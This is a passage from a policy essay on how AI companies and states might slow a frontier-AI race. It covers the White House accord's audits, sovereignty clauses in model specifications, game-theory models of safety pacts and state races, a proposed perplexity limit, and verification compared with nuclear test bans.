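The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. A break-in by a model would also be hard to classify. The companies agreed to ensure that their models don't hack other systems, but the accord mentions identifying and resolving issues promptly, so a company could present a quickly contained break-in as evidence that its controls worked.

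The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings.

Deadlines have since made parts of the accord easier to check. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. From 1 January, anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a deadline that its rivals also accepted. But the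 auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Anthropic and OpenAI had also already appointed evaluators, so meeting the December deadline will reveal little about either company.

The January standards will matter more than the deadline for auditors, provided the public can read them. The administration has kept another standard confidential, the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release. In September, advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A company might follow such a framework perfectly without improving its public reputation, because outsiders can't compare its conduct with rules they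 haven't seen.

### Sovereignty clauses

Patell and Guest consider how developers could reassure foreign rivals by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications. The United States has already pledged to follow this principle, for example in the UN Charter. A model trained on it would be less likely to help attack another state or overthrow its government. Patell and Guest compare the idea to proposals for AI that follows treaties. They think the clause would have some value as a signal even if people in the United States could easily get around it, and more if institutions made it difficult to remove.

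Rivals would have trouble recognising a breach of a clause on respecting sovereignty, because states disagree about what sovereignty forbids. One government might count an online influence campaign or the theft of secrets as a violation, while another might see both as ordinary statecraft. A narrower clause would be easier to apply. For example, a specification could require a model to refuse any request to disable another country's power grid, hospitals or nuclear command systems, and a rival government could test the public version of the model by making thousands of such requests.

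The rival would learn much less about the versions it can't use, which are the ones it has most reason to fear. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft expects some authorised organisations, including those working in national security, to need capabilities that its ordinary settings don't provide. When Anthropic published its constitution, it said that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. A sovereignty clause would reassure a foreign government only if it also covered models built for the military and someone that government trusted could confirm this.

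The developer may not be free to keep the clause either. The Pentagon has demanded that Anthropic lift restrictions on military use, and a government that wanted to attack a rival could also demand the removal of a sovereignty clause. A law or treaty requiring the clause would make its removal harder to hide and make the clause a promise by the state.

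## Whether rival companies and states would act on the evidence

Even a promise that outsiders can understand and check can slow a race only if the developer's rivals are rushing because they fear falling behind. It won't slow rivals that would gain by rushing whatever the developer does.

### Agreements between companies

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied both kinds of rival in a mathematical model where two companies race towards a large prize. A careful company pays a small cost at every step and moves at speed 1. A careless company pays nothing and moves faster, at 1.5 times the speed in the paper's main example, but risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings. The table shows a company's average payoff per round in that example at two levels of risk, calculated from the paper's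 formulas.

| The company's conduct | Payoff if the risk of disaster is 60% | Payoff if the risk is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a careful rival | 51 | 51 |
| Careless, with a careful rival | 61 | 46 |
| Careful, with a careless rival | 1 | 1 |
| Careless, with a careless rival | 31 | 23 |

When the risk is 60 per cent, a company that knows its rival is careful earns 10 more by being careless, so proof of the rival's care gives it a reason to rush. When the risk is 70 per cent, the company earns 5 more by being careful too, so the same proof gives it a reason to slow down.

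Even then, care may not spread. Companies in the model tend to copy whatever earns the most, and a careful company that meets a careless one gets almost nothing. In this example, once the risk passes 33 per cent, companies would be better off if all of them were careful, but copying tends to spread carelessness until the risk passes 78 per cent.

Han and colleagues therefore let the companies make agreements. Two companies can promise each other to be careful before they race, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. If one breaks it, the other can slow the offender down by slowing itself down too, or an institution such as the European Union can slow the offender instead. Nobody can punish a company that never agreed. Some companies sign and cheat, while others keep their word but leave punishment to others. In the lower part of the range where companies need agreements, the most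 successful companies keep their promises, punish partners that cheat, and are careless towards any rival that refuses to sign. Rivals can't exploit their care because they are careful only with companies that have made the same promise.

The punishment has to hurt the cheat much more than the punisher. In the favourable case, the cheat's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher stays ahead. If punishing lowers the punisher's speed by a full unit, the punisher stops while the cheat keeps moving, and some cheats survive. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead, which would hurt the punisher less.

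In the model, companies always notice a breach, so agreements look easier to enforce than they are. The model also includes only the risk-taker's losses from a disaster, which is partly why Han and colleagues regard punishing every risk as over-regulation when the danger is low. If a disaster also harmed bystanders, the public would want companies to be careful at much lower levels of risk than the companies would choose.

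### What rivals did after September

On the day Amodei published his September essay, Elon Musk and Sam Altman both said on social media that they shared his concerns, according to KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Their posts don't show that either would slow down, since a company that meant to keep racing could have endorsed the essay too. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. The delay could be expensive for OpenAI's investors, but it doesn't slow research.

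OpenAI changed its conduct in November by admitting embedded evaluators, although on narrower terms than Anthropic gave METR. But it had copied a way of checking promises, which would not slow anyone down without a promise to go slower. OpenAI also shelved a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, though the model's poor test results gave the company its own reasons to do so.

KMUW quotes David Sacks, the presidential adviser, telling the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", because they could face huge damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. The motive matters more to an overseer trying to judge a company's character than to a competitor, which can slow down without falling behind if the others really are slowing down, whether from conscience or fear of lawsuits.

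On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal for slowing down together. He wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman backed the idea and linked it to the standards that companies had agreed to develop under the White House Accord.

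Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability, *p*, to each word or fragment of a word (a *token*) that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity is the average of

−log p

over all the tokens, so a lower score means better prediction. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 40 per cent. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be.

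He did not propose a first limit or a date. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the essay did not announce an agreement between companies or a rule in force, and that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants. It adds that the scores come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code and can't be compared directly with scores on other data.

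Even testing models on the same text would not be enough to compare them, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative log probabilities of the tokens add up to 800 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens averages 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 800 longer tokens averages 1.00 and looks much less capable, since lower scores are better. Companies could correct for this by averaging over characters, but someone would still have to hold the test passages and run them on unreleased models.

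A perplexity limit would also miss improvements that companies make after a model's first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although almost three years separated them. A limit just below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed the whole development of reasoning models. Pachocki accepts that developers would need other measurements too. thezvi also quotes a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who thought limiting perplexity was at least much better than limiting computing power alone, since companies keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

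OpenAI made a real sacrifice by publishing its scores, because they show competitors how far it has got. This sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than Altman's September post. But the proposal lacks most of what made agreements work in Han and colleagues' model: other companies that have accepted the same limit, a way to detect violations, and a penalty for them.

### Four kinds of race between states

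A government may be able to slow its own companies down, but it also has to consider what other governments will do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would each find it in their own interest to pause developing superintelligence. Most of the paper's contributors work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two are at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

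Each state in the model either races or pauses. Four quantities determine its choice:

- The *capability gap*, Δ, is the leader's head start over the laggard.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0, if the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of losing control*, C, is how bad uncontrolled AI would be for both states, compared with a benefit of 1 from winning safely.
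- *Technological uncertainty*, σ, is how unsure everyone is that superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Let *s* be the chance that a racing state avoids catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a state that pauses is worth an extra head start of 1 − s, or 0.15. A state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if

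C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

and it will pause even if it expects its rival to race if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

Here B is (1 − s)/σ, and L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues name the four situations that can result, and the table gives the values of C that produce each when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

| Capability gap | Preemption: both race | Subversion: only the laggard races | Trust: both race or both pause | Safe Harmony: both pause |
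|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Never | Below 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |

Reassurance can change the outcome only in Trust, where each state wants to pause if the other will. The more a state fears losing control (C), the less reassurance it needs. If the two states are equally capable, each has to be at least 79 per cent sure that the other will pause when C is 2, 48 per cent sure when C is 3, and 20 per cent sure when C is 5.

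In Preemption, reassurance is useless because at least one state would race even if it were certain that the other had paused, and the other would then race to keep up. In Safe Harmony, reassurance is unnecessary. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard, knowing this, races to take advantage of the pause, so better proof of the leader's restraint would not help.

With these figures, Trust disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13. A credible reputation for restraint is therefore most useful between states that are nearly level, and does little to hold back one that is far behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result with human participants. Pairs of participants played rival companies and chose safe or unsafe development over an average of ten rounds. Falling behind drove them toward unsafe development.

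An agreement to share the benefits of AI might slow a race that no amount of reassurance or good character could, because it would reduce the winner's advantage. If equally capable states expected an advantage of 0.7 instead of 1, they would escape Preemption once C passed 0.8. If σ were 0.2 and the winner still took everything, they would escape it at the same level of C, and both would pause without any need for trust once C passed 2.2.

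The model assumes that pausing removes all danger of losing control, which strengthens the case for a pause. If a year's delay reduced the danger only slightly, a state would have less reason to accept it. Roussel and colleagues also point out that they treat the race as a single decision by two unified states, whereas an American president, for example, has to think about the next election.

Some argue that people increasingly fear losing control of AI and that a pause may be closer than people assume. Much of their evidence comes from Western researchers, polls of Americans, and safety summits that began in 2023. It shows that more people are worried, but not how much the leaders who would order a pause fear losing control compared with losing the race.

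### How Washington and Beijing received the call

The September essay gave some indication of both governments' views. President Trump said the next day that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that a moratorium would let China get ahead. In a later post, quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, Trump mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and said that a strong president and the government's existing powers were enough of a guardrail.

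Johnson was describing Subversion, in which a leader that pauses gives the laggard a chance to overtake it. Trump's position is harder to fit into the model. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead at a year or more and gave it as a reason not to slow down. In the model, a leader that is far ahead loses little by pausing, because it will probably win anyway. If it still wants to race, it must think that losing control would do relatively little harm, or that its lead is less secure than it says. Trump's dismissal of the warnings suggests that the first explanation is at least partly right.

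Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, cited Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

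Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips. Business Today's *'Whoever wins AI, wins'* quotes his warning that holding back from building AI could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the Los Angeles Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power.

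Chinese officials could believe everything Anthropic says about its tests and safeguards and still regard the company as hostile. They want to know whether an American slowdown would leave China weaker, and Amodei told them that he wanted the United States to stay ahead. His candour on this point might reassure an American regulator, but it makes Chinese officials more wary. Even if Anthropic had offered Beijing better terms, it could not have bound Washington to them, because the government controls chip exports and the president had just rejected the slowdown.

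State media are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately think, and their response was mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* describes a China Daily article that dismissed the essay as a response to Chinese competition but also urged China and the United States to cooperate on risks neither could manage alone. At their summit in September, Xi Jinping told Trump that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese government may fear losing control of AI and still doubt an American company that proposes a remedy.

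The summit produced a modest agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks by November. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. One likely reason for a report is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Without compulsory reporting in the United States, Beijing would hear only about incidents that American companies chose to disclose or that officials discovered themselves.

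*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 17 November, public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. But a rival would learn more about a government's intentions from a prompt warning about an embarrassing accident than from another speech on responsible AI.

### What states could verify

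A slowdown would require far more evidence than an incident channel would. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from past security agreements and concludes that states would need robust ways to detect cheating on AI, which might include inspections and access to code and data centres. How much intrusion they would accept depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Fear of losing control therefore makes states more willing to pause and to accept inspectors.

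*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks on large-scale computing. They include security features inside AI chips, separate equipment outside them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Inspectors might tap a data centre's network, estimate its activity with sensors, or rerun part of a declared computation to see whether the results match. A state that had tampered with its chips would also have to deceive the sensors and keep its engineers quiet. The study has a chapter on unsolved problems.

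Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a pause could fail for lack of verification even if it were in every state's interest, and cite *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Harack, Trager and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many verification methods would also work for domestic rules, so the United States or China could try them on its own companies before letting in foreign inspectors. The same paper adds that Washington might not need an agreement if export controls and strong security preserved its lead, a policy Beijing objects to.

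Nuclear arms control offers two precedents. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because small ones looked much like earthquakes on a seismograph, and the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States had come down to seven a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

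The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 tested ways to check compliance with a rule that was hard to verify from a distance. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how accurately they could measure each other's explosions. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and the next month American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. One American method tracked how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. Negotiators agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

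A limit on the computing power used to train a model would raise a similar measurement problem. If the limit were 10²⁶ calculations and inspectors' estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, an illegal run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ could look legal at 0.9 × 10²⁶, and a legal run of 0.6 × 10²⁶ could look like a breach at 1.2 × 10²⁶. If a joint experiment reduced the possible error to a factor of 1.2, the illegal run would appear as at least 1.5 × 10²⁶ and the legal one as at most 0.72 × 10²⁶, so inspectors could tell which run broke the limit.

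| AI commitment | How a rival state could check it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Release no model above an agreed capability | Test the models on sale | The 1963 ban |
| Build no data centre above a certain size | Satellite images and estimates of power use | The 1963 ban |
| Keep training runs below a computing limit | Chip counts and instruments on site | The 1988 experiment |
| Stay within a perplexity limit | Common test passages, run on unreleased models | The 1988 experiment |
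| Don't use new models to speed up AI research | Very little from outside | The underground tests left out in 1963 |
| Train models to respect other states' sovereignty | Tests on site, which could miss a hidden disposition | None |

An agreement limited to what states can see from a distance would be the easiest to reach, but it might push dangerous work out of sight, as the 1963 test ban pushed nuclear testing underground. For example, a ban on releasing powerful models would leave companies free to use them internally to build better ones, which is what worries Amodei most.

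The comparison with 1988 has limits too. Instruments can measure the energy of an explosion without revealing how the bomb works, but inspecting a training run closely might reveal how to copy it. The superpowers also ran their experiment when relations were improving, so their willingness to cooperate may have led to the verification rather than resulted from it. Trump told reporters after the September summit that he was "not looking to open it up", which makes a similar exchange with China unlikely for now.

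A more limited experiment would give away less. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Each country could train a small model on public data with ordinary chips, while the other's experts estimated how much computing power it had used. American companies could do something similar without waiting for either government. METR already has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If they consented, it could run the same test passages on their unreleased models and check whether the scores are comparable enough to support a common limit.
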